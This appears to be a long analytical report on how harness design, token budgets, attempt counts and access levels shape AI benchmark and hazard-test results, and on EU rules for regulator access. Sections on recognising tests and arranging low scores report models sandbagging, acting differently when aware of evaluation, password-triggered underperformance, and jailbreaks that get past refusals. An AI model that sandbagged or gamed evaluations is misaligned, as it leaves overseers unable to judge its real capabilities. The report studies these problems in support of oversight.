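Astra's best scores were 62.7% in Standard and 99.9% in Provider Adapter. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher in Provider Adapter than its best result in Standard. At that setting it presumably had little private reasoning to retain, so summaries or some other part of Provider Adapter probably produced most of the gain. This agrees with the Gemini experiment.

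Astra scored lower in Standard with a little reasoning than with none, possibly because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which Standard keeps. With a little reasoning, it might do the same work privately and lose it. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so chance may also have contributed.

Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with it on the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both harnesses. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every run in the table exceeded that limit, so even this careful tester did not strictly follow its own written procedure.

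ARC Prize reports both Standard and Provider Adapter results because it thinks they measure different things. Standard compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that an AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games through that interface. Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's policy is now to report the two results separately and label the harness each time, much as SPEC does for its base and peak results.

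### How the labels got lost

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote said that OpenAI had changed two settings for Astra's run "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. The footnote did not mention that the other two models had run in the official harness without those settings.

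The comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had published it without mentioning the harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, so replacing Sol with Astra accounts for 54.9 points of the apparent 92.1-point gain. The other 37.2 points came from changing Astra's harness.

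The finding that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels also comes from Provider Adapter. ARC Prize stated this clearly, but a reader could easily assume the result holds in any harness.

### The case for the developer's harness

OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A harness that deletes this reasoning after each action therefore tests the model under conditions that users of those products do not encounter. If a regulator wants to know how well a product learns an unfamiliar task, the official score is probably too low. The EU's code of practice also supports this view, since it calls for elicitation that matches how people will use a model.

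The comparison with people also supports OpenAI. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI the same test. Its human players had no notepad or computer code, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. Under Standard, the model can't do this and has to rely on written notes instead.

The boundary of "the model" is also hard to define. In its launch paper, ARC Prize said that official scores would use no harness, but accepted that models might use their own tools behind the API, where testers could not see them. A company could therefore have built the same memory feature into its API and satisfied the rule. Excluding the feature only because the tester has to switch it on seems arbitrary.

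### The case for a shared harness

A shared harness such as Standard keeps each company's own memory system out of the comparison. Standard is still not neutral, because it rewards writing compact notes, and Astra is unusually good at that. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a kind of algebraic shorthand for positions, rules and plans. But every model tested with Standard faces the same demand for compact notes.

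ARC Prize also has a reason to want memory it can read. In Standard, everything the model carries from one turn to the next is visible text, while Provider Adapter sends back private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the organisation designed the benchmark with auditing in mind and records reasoning traces with each run.

When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on the previous version of the benchmark, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to colours, although the prompt had not given the mapping or named the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data. The final answers alone would not have provided this evidence.

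OpenAI has the better argument about its products, but ARC Prize is more persuasive on comparing models and checking how they reached their answers. If the Gemini results hold for other models, a shared harness that kept readable summaries and notes would recover much of the lost performance without hidden memory. This may be a workable compromise, because the tester could compare models fairly and still read the information each model kept.

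### Matching the harness to the claim

OpenAI had made a similar distinction in its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators. It recommends a different choice of harness for each of three claims.

| Claim | Suitable harness | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain kind of task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | The harness, elicitation advice, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up is realistic |
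| One model outperforms another | One shared harness, or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared conditions, their cost and their known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand attack | A set-up that produces the strongest attack a realistic opponent could make | The safeguards tested, the attack method and harness, and the effort allowed |

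Provider Adapter suits claims about a model's strongest performance, and Standard suits comparisons. Neither tests safeguards. To test them, a developer might have to allow a harness built specifically for the attack, because a skilled attacker could build one too.

The playbook also explains how to change a shared harness while keeping results comparable. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and tested models again under the new conditions. It therefore did not have to compare results from the new harness with results from the old one.

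OpenAI has an interest in this advice, because treating weak harnesses as measurement failures helps a company whose models score much better in its own harness. The playbook also suggests OpenAI's Codex as a harness that coding evaluators could use for every model. Codex is open source, so outsiders can inspect it, but it can work poorly with a rival's model, as *PolyWorkBench* found with Claude Opus 4.8. The advice does not always favour OpenAI, though, since strong elicitation can also make its models look more dangerous and bring extra restrictions.

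OpenAI did not fully follow its own playbook when it launched Astra. The playbook says that evaluators who compare systems in different optimised set-ups should label the comparison as a system comparison or a strong-elicitation comparison. The launch table had no such label.

### Five questions about a proposed change

Most of the questions for deciding whether a change is legitimate come from Chollet's reply. He asked whether the company had developed the feature for the benchmark, whether all users could have it, and whether the settings were disclosed. OpenAI's argument adds the question of whether the deployed product uses the feature. Because a developer could tune a change to the test questions, it also matters whether the developer settled on the change before seeing the results.

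| Question | Retained reasoning and compaction | A solver built for these games | The best of many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the feature general? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can all users have it? | Yes, through the API | Only if its makers release it | Yes, if they can pay |
| Does the deployed product use it? | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Was it fixed before the results? | Not in July, but yes by September | Often not | Only if the tester set the number of attempts |
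| Did the developer disclose it? | Yes, but not next to every comparison | Depends on the developer | Only if the number of attempts is given |

OpenAI's settings do well on the first question. OpenAI had reported in its May playbook that compaction helped GPT-5.5 in simulated cyberattacks, so the feature existed before the July experiment and was useful outside ARC-AGI-3. SPEC asks for similar evidence when it checks whether a compiler improvement works only on SPEC's own benchmark. However, the evidence about GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI itself.

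The July result is weaker evidence because OpenAI chose the settings after seeing a low score and studying the model's attempts. It then reported results on public games. OpenAI had little room to tune, because it used two settings that it already recommended to customers, but it could have left out other experiments that failed. The September result is much better evidence because the settings were known by then, the model was new, and ARC Prize ran the test on games that were not public.

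Whether a feature matches the deployed product can also change quickly. At Astra's launch, OpenAI gave Codex a different memory system, which keeps notes and lets the model search earlier parts of its work. It was an experimental option that users could switch on, but OpenAI said it would become the default for Astra within weeks. A test with ordinary compaction would then no longer match Codex exactly. A regulator therefore needs the harness's name, version and date.

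A change can pass all five questions and still not suit the claim the test is meant to support. Retained reasoning is appropriate for measuring OpenAI's product, but adding it only for OpenAI's model would spoil a controlled comparison with other models. A feature that fails some of the questions may still be appropriate in a test of whether a model is dangerous, if an attacker could build that feature.

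### A solver built for the games

*ARC-AGI-3* gives an extreme example of a task-specific harness. ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. Its score would be reproducible but would not measure a model's ability. ARC Prize therefore leaves scores from the public games off its official leaderboard. It also tries to exclude harnesses that contain strategies for this type of game, even if their designers have not seen the games in the test.

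In most harnesses, the designer supplies some help and the model does the rest. ARC Prize's best-known example, originally described in *ARC-AGI-3*, is a harness from a Duke University research team that reportedly scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers could not yet see.

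The Duke harness let the model write Python code to search its record of past actions. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with Duke's. In another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize calls this clear evidence that success with a specially engineered harness on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also described the 97.1% as coming from a "known" game and the 0% from an unfamiliar one. But neither TR87 nor BP35 is among the three games that the paper lists as the harness's targets. By that list, the harness worked extremely well on one new game and failed completely on another. These results show that success on one game is poor evidence of success on the next, but they do not show that performance falls between known and unknown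 games. ARC Prize gave no average for the remaining games, so it is unclear which result was more typical.

Later harnesses got near-perfect scores with Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness built from a general software kit, with file tools and a command line. The kit itself passes most of the five questions, and the company released its code. But the company also wrote software that converted the game grid to text, saved the current board and the history in separate files, and ran plans from a third file. Part of this design came from PRO-LONG, a harness that researchers had tested on ARC-AGI-3.

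Strands Agents compares its score of 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%. Its run covered 25 games, the number in the public set, while the official score came from the semi-private set, so the two scores differ in harness and apparently also in games. NVIDIA also reports raising Opus 5 from a 30% baseline to 100% with its AVO system, and attributes the result to the complete system.

These results are still informative. In the Strands run, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts to analyse the games rather than replaying a person's moves. A regulator could reasonably take the run as evidence that Opus 5 may well be able to solve every public game with a command line and a skilled engineer's help. The run is much weaker evidence of how Opus 5 would do alone, or of whether it is better than a model tested without those tools. When ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, it treated the results as the combined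 performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize has two separate places for this work, a community leaderboard and a competition. Anyone may submit a score to the leaderboard, and ARC Prize does not verify these scores by default. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the competition's first milestone prize went to Tufa Labs for a small model that plays by writing Python, much as the Duke system did.

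### The best of many attempts

Repeated attempts raise a different problem. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of solving every task in one attempt. Its chance of solving a task at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

OpenAI reports such figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how software functions without its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt, so the formula predicts about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴ ≈ 0.96), but Sol solved only 68.7%. It evidently failed repeatedly on many of the same tasks, so extra attempts helped much less than the formula predicts. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

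Giving a model four attempts is appropriate in a test of dangerous capabilities if a real attacker could also try four times and recognise success. Someone attacking a server usually can, unless the first failure raises an alarm. OpenAI recommends also reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $20 and one in four succeeds, a success costs about $80 on average, which would do little to deter a criminal gang.

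Repeated attempts would suit ARC-AGI-3 less well. The benchmark measures learning on first contact, and ARC Prize gave its human players only one attempt at each game. Choosing the best of several complete runs would reward luck, and a user who cannot see the scores could not pick the best run. Trying several settings and reporting the highest score has a similar effect. OpenAI's launch table openly reports each model's highest score at any reasoning effort. For Astra in Provider Adapter, that score was only 1.3 points higher than the score at maximum effort.

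A score should also be labeled with the budget used to achieve it. In December 2024, Chollet announced two scores for OpenAI's o3 on the first version of the benchmark (quoted in Willison, 2024). The model scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Reporting both scores let readers see how much of the performance depended on a budget that few users could afford.

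Models being compared should have the same number of attempts. Astra led Sol on SRE-Bench by 32.1 points when each had one attempt and by 30.5 points when each had four. If OpenAI had compared Astra's four attempts with Sol's one, the lead would have appeared to be 43.3 points.

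## How can a weak set-up hide a dangerous capability?

OpenAI wanted a higher score on ARC-AGI-3 because high scores help to sell a model. But a high score on a hazard test, which checks whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, costs the developer money and time. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when the company classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved versions and monitored its activity inside the company. It also began monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, adds that the company paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

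A developer could avoid such burdens by testing weakly, and every number it reported could still be accurate. A team with a launch date and a limited budget may do this without bad faith, simply by running the tests it already has. Developers do not always avoid a burdensome rating. OpenAI gave one to Astra, and an alarming score can also advertise a powerful model. But under-elicitation is still the error a regulator should fear most in a hazard test, because it can leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

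A model that completes a task in a hazard test can do it in that set-up, but a model that fails might succeed in a stronger one. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI in cyberattacks, therefore treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It describes how researchers discovered only after a system's release that it consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users encoded the request.

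### Small budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out whole attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. OpenAI reports in its playbook that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. If 59% is a relative gain, a model that had completed 10 steps of an attack could complete about 16 with the larger budget.

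AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found a similar effect on shorter tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also gained from larger budgets, but less than those released in November 2025. A budget that was large enough for one generation of models can therefore be too small for the next.

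Success rates in the study rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points, and the model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens. If the danger threshold were 20%, the model would be below it at 2 million and 10 million tokens but above it at 50 million.

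The larger tests were not especially expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, although the total rises when many tasks are each run several times. The institute warns that its results cover only cyber tasks, and that METR's work suggests the gains from more tokens may not continue for all software engineering. Even on cyber tasks, 50 million tokens may be too few to show a model's full ability. OpenAI reports that when AISI later tested GPT-5.5 with limits of 50 million tokens on short tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges, performance kept improving up to both limits.

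### Few attempts

One of those ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an evaluator who made only five attempts would have a 59% chance of seeing no successes (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Even a much lower success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds in 3% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others:

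| Attempts | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.97¹⁰ | 26% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ | 95% |

A regulator might classify a model as dangerous if it completes an attack in at least 10% of attempts. This model would be well below that threshold, but a criminal gang that could spend $1,000 on 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

To keep the gang's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts below 10%, the threshold for a single attempt would have to be about 0.1% (1 − 0.9^(1/100) ≈ 0.001). An evaluator would then need about 2,800 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the model was below that threshold. Few evaluators could run that many attempts at a long attack.

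The same arithmetic applies to tests that allow several attempts. OpenAI ran each scenario in its own cyber ranges 16 times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. This rule is sensible for a hazard test because even a rare success counts. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of 15 scenarios, but 16 failures in the remaining one are compatible with a success rate as high as 17% per attempt, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17).

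Extra attempts often help less than the formula predicts, as Sol's results on SRE-Bench showed. If the model averages 3% because it always solves three tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, extra attempts don't raise its score. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of AISI's expert-level tasks in one attempt. The formula predicts that it would solve 99.6% within five attempts, but it solved 90.5%.

On a real target, attackers may also learn something from a failed attempt that makes the next one easier, even if the failure risks raising an alarm. Evaluators should therefore measure success over many attempts directly where possible, and use the formula only as a rough guide.

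### Bare harnesses and missing training

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools or a harness often succeed with them. A simple harness can still be useful for comparing models. AISI uses one, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to estimate time horizons for cyber tasks, and says that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. An official who read the resulting figures as the most a model could do would badly underestimate it.

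Evaluators can also miss a capability by testing a model without fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular kind of task. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* includes fine-tuning among the institute's methods for drawing out capabilities. Leaving it out matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain them outside the developer's control. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues that developers of these models should therefore test them with fine-tuning before release. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and doesn't offer fine-tuning, a misuser would have to steal the model to fine-tune it.

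Developers often do not report how hard they tried to draw out a model's full capabilities, a process called elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, checked what eight developers had reported about elicitation for models available in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods, though OpenAI did not specify which evaluations used custom training or a special harness. The institute found no description of methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done more than they published, but outsiders could not tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked a capability or that the test had failed to bring it out.

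### Refusals and earlier versions

A model with its safeguards on may refuse a hazardous task that it could perform. Suppose it refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out. The evaluator can't tell from either figure how many of the refused tasks the model could have solved.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by testing a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI gave both AISI and the American institute CAISI such a version of GPT-5.5, along with a version representative of the launch model. In part of CAISI's work, its experts used the launch version and switched to the other after a refusal.

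OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that a refusal may remove little capability. The company searched for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's refusals across many requests. OpenAI reports that, with the separate systems that block harmful output turned off, Sol scored 83.6% on a cybersecurity benchmark without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best one OpenAI found. With those systems on, the jailbreak worked 10% of the time at first and never after OpenAI improved its defences. That last result is evidence about the defences, and Sol would be just as capable if they failed. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours, although it had more inside information than a real attacker would.

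Outside evaluators who test before release often receive an unfinished version of the model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six of ten. Chance could easily produce that difference with so few attempts. But the later version, which customers and partners received, might have been twice as likely to complete the attack, so the earlier result was a poor basis for judging the later version's danger.

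### Stopping when the result is reassuring

Evaluators have limited time, so they often start with quick tests and investigate further only if the results are worrying. In its early work, AISI planned three tiers of testing. Automated tests would take a few days, and a concerning or surprising result would lead to one or two weeks of more careful work, including elicitation designed for the model. If that also raised concerns, experts would spend several weeks investigating.

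This is an efficient use of staff, but it gives the least scrutiny to the models that score poorly on the quick tests. If those tests catch 80% of dangerous capabilities, the whole process will miss at least 20%, however good the later tiers are. AISI acknowledged that its automated tests gave low confidence of finding a model's full abilities, and treated the rate of such misses as an open question.

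After Sol scored low on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's staff read the model's attempts, found a problem with the harness and reran the test. A team has much less reason to look for a fault after a low score on a hazard test, because that is the result it hoped for. If it investigates only high scores, it will remove errors that make the model look dangerous and keep those that make it look safe, so even an entirely honest team could produce biased results.

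### Models that recognise a test

A model can also lower its own score by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness (recognising, or appearing to recognise, a test) makes this possible, but the model would also need a reason to fail. Apollo Research therefore gives the model a reason and checks whether its accuracy falls.

Some models have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in evaluations. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 doing this to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo also found that goals in the model's instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behaviour, so these cases are weak evidence of how often a model would sandbag in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports sandbagging in a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

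GPT-5.5 did better, answering 99.6% of the questions in one test correctly and 100% in two others, even though Apollo led it to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove capabilities or block its release. But in 52% of the samples from the first test, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In some samples, it explicitly identified a test for sandbagging. Without the incentive to underperform, the share showing signs of recognition fell from 52% to 0%, so the incentive itself apparently helped the model recognise the test.

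GPT-5.5's behaviour has at least two possible explanations. It may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised a test of honesty. Apollo's result is evidence against simple, obvious sandbagging, but it cannot show what the model would do in a hazard test that it did not recognise as a test of honesty.

Results for newer models have not settled the question. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not fall when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. It stated awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI notes in its account of Apollo's work that Sol may have been less aware of being tested, or its awareness may have been less visible. In one sandbagging test, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. These rates depend heavily on the tests and settings, so figures from separate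 reports are not directly comparable.

Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo's tests, which covered deception and sabotage, lasted three days. Given the awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. Earlier in 2026, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to that model's system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo had seen high levels of stated awareness and did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments.

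A model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which covert harmful behaviour increased when the model's awareness was reduced, and decreased when it was raised. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns how models choose to behave. There is less evidence that awareness lowers scores on capability tests, and most of it comes from tests like Apollo's that give the model a reason to score low.

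### Could a developer arrange a low score?

A developer could also train a model to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes models that do badly on a task unless a trigger, such as a password, appears in the prompt. One team built the models and another tried to identify them. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when the trigger was present, and the difference had to be repeatable and statistically significant. The first team could also build harmless models meant to look suspicious, because an auditor who treats every low score as sandbagging would wrongly accuse developers whose models are just weak.

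A company could use the same technique to pass a hazard test, much as Volkswagen's software kept a car's emissions low until it determined that the car wasn't being tested. Training may not be necessary, as OpenAI found that Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when instructed to.

These experiments show that a model can be made to underperform deliberately, but not that any company has done this to mislead a regulator. A dishonest developer could more easily set a small token budget, make few attempts and count refusals as failures, then describe each choice as a way to save money. A hidden password would be hard to explain if an employee reported it, but a limit of 2 million tokens would look like an ordinary decision. Regulators are therefore more likely to encounter a weak set-up than a model secretly trained to underperform, and they would find it difficult to prove that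 the developer intended to mislead them.

### When elicitation goes too far

Stronger elicitation does not always make a test more accurate, because it can give the model help that no realistic misuser would have. The EU's code of practice asks developers to match the abilities of likely misusers, and at least one company has adopted a similar rule. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that the resources used for elicitation should reflect those available to the people in each threat scenario. The study scores this part of the framework at 75% and says that the company should explain what resources it assumes those people have.

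Suppose five specialists spend three months building a harness for one kind of attack. Success with that harness would be good evidence of what a government's hackers could do with the model, but it would overstate the danger from a lone amateur. AISI suggests that tests for risks from inexperienced people should imitate their limited skill, for example by using prompts from recorded conversations with them.

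That argument gets weaker once the model has been on sale for a while, because somebody may publish the specialists' harness, and the amateur can then download it. AISI lists new agent frameworks from outside developers as a reason to test a model again after release. A developer should therefore consider the tools people may get while the model is on the market, as well as those they have at launch.

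The test environment can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The network that GPT-5.5 attacked had no active defences, and AISI's ranges leave out many other features of real companies. AISI therefore concluded only that the model might be able to attack small, poorly protected business networks to which the attacker already had access. Repeated attempts also help less when success is hard to recognise. For example, someone with 100 AI-written laboratory procedures would have to try them to find the one that works.

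The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations underestimate or overestimate risk. They usually test one tool at a time, although a real project might combine several AI systems. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare and expensive. Overestimating risk can also do harm. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber functions for vetted users, so an exaggerated danger rating could keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems.

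One way to set a realistic budget is to use the cost per success, Irregular's preferred measure. AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult tasks, this cost is high at very small budgets because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A gang choosing among thousands of companies would probably work near the budget where each success costs least, but an attacker determined to reach one particular hospital or power station might spend far more. A developer that reports results at several budgets lets the regulator judge both cases.

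## Can a developer influence a test the regulator runs itself?

A regulator that suspects a developer used too small a budget or too few attempts can run the test itself. It then controls the tasks, the scoring and usually the harness, but not the model. American officials can take a washing machine to an independent laboratory, but a model such as GPT-6 Astra normally stays on servers that its developer controls. The regulator sends it requests over the internet. The developer also supplies the interface, the default settings and the documentation, and often advises the regulator on how to get good results.

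Open-weight models are an exception because a regulator can download the files and run them on its own machines. The developer then has little influence on the test beyond the documentation it provides.

### What the developer still controls

The developer decides which version of the model answers the regulator's requests. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither the European Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 was given to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Techzine adds that ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which has different safeguards. A valid result for one version may not hold for the other, and a regulator needs proof of which version it tested.

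Rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can use a model, can weaken a test even if nobody changes the harness. Suppose a regulator plans ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, which could take 50 billion tokens in total. If the interface handles 2 million tokens a minute and access lasts a week, the regulator can use only about 20 billion, enough for four full attempts per task. If the model solves a task in 10% of attempts, the chance of seeing no success on that task rises from 35% to 66%. Slow responses also weaken a test if the harness stops each attempt after a fixed time.

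A result is harder to interpret when the evaluator cannot see the model's reasoning. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR said that it lacked information important for interpreting the results and that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. This is slightly overstated, because Apollo Research can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's accuracy with and without a reason to fail. But reasoning traces can help an evaluator determine whether a model failed a task deliberately or was unable to solve it.

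Safeguards left on during a test can lower the score by causing refusals, and developers often use several layers of them. If the developer switches off only the separate systems that block harmful output, the model may still refuse because of its training.

A developer that hosts the model can usually log every question the regulator asks. It could then train the next model on those questions or write a filter that blocks them. Even an honest developer would learn which dangers the regulator checks for. The first test might be valid, but a later test with the same questions would be less trustworthy.

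Evaluators need long enough access to find faults in their harness, fix them and run the tasks again. Uuk describes broad agreement among outside evaluators that longer access allows more thorough testing. Good documentation also helps by saving them days of experiments. ARC Prize's July harness lacked two memory settings that OpenAI already recommended to its customers. An evaluator is even less likely to use a feature that the developer has not documented.

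### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a paper that Uuk cites, separate three aspects of access: what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it and how long they have. The paper proposes three levels for describing an evaluator's position:

| Level | Access to the model | Information |
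|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator can also see or change some of the model's workings | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internals in full, including its weights | Comprehensive |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or retrain it. Uuk reports that outside evaluators typically get only black-box access.

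More access reduces the risk of missing a dangerous capability, but it also creates security risks. A regulator that held the weights of a model like Astra would attract thieves. An official checking whether ordinary users can get past a product's safeguards could do much of the work at AL1, but one claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability needs considerably more access. Publishing the access level with the score would let readers judge whether the evaluator had enough access to support the claim.

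### The EU's power to demand access

The EU's answer to these problems begins with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the text of the provision that lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The process can run as follows:

1. The AI Office requests documents and other information under Article 91. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards.
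2. After consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Office may begin an evaluation on either of two grounds. The information it gathered may be insufficient to judge whether the provider has complied with the Act, or the Office may want to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel.
3. The Commission requests access to the model. It must state its purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing.
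4. The Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission, runs the evaluation.

The provider therefore knows that a test is coming and why. In the dialogue, it can explain which tools its model needs, which makes under-elicitation less likely. It can also steer officials towards the risks and tasks it has already studied.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 2 of the regulation deals with most of the channels described above. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access, and may set minimum performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it can handle in a given time). In the rate-limit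 example, the Commission could require enough throughput for all ten attempts.

Access can include the model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can match or exceed the access that the provider's own employees have. Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. A provider could still argue that a particular limit was not material, but it would have to explain why its own staff did not face the same limit.

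The Commission may require a provider to disable logging of the test, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This is harder to enforce than the other powers because officials cannot easily see what a company records on its own servers. A provider might also object that it would be harder to notice a dangerous model misbehaving without logs. The regulator's harness can keep its own transcripts, but these would not show everything that happens on the provider's servers.

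The Commission could avoid much of this problem by running the model itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German outlet Heise, reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

Articles 3 and 4 cover the independent experts. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep information secure and remain independent throughout their appointment. The Commission can choose them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* publishes the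 members' declarations of interest and notes that most members work in academia.

A provider may object to an expert it believes lacks the required independence or expertise. This gives the provider some influence over who runs the test, but not a veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert on these grounds only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves them.

### What the regulation leaves open

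The regulation does not mention harnesses, so the Commission could use one written by its own staff, by an appointed expert or by the model's developer. The Capgemini consortium may do much of the cyber testing, and ITPro says it will also design technical methods for checking compliance. Capgemini is large enough that it could easily have contracts with model providers. The Commission would have to consider those contracts before appointing the firm to run an Article 92 evaluation, but they would not automatically disqualify it.

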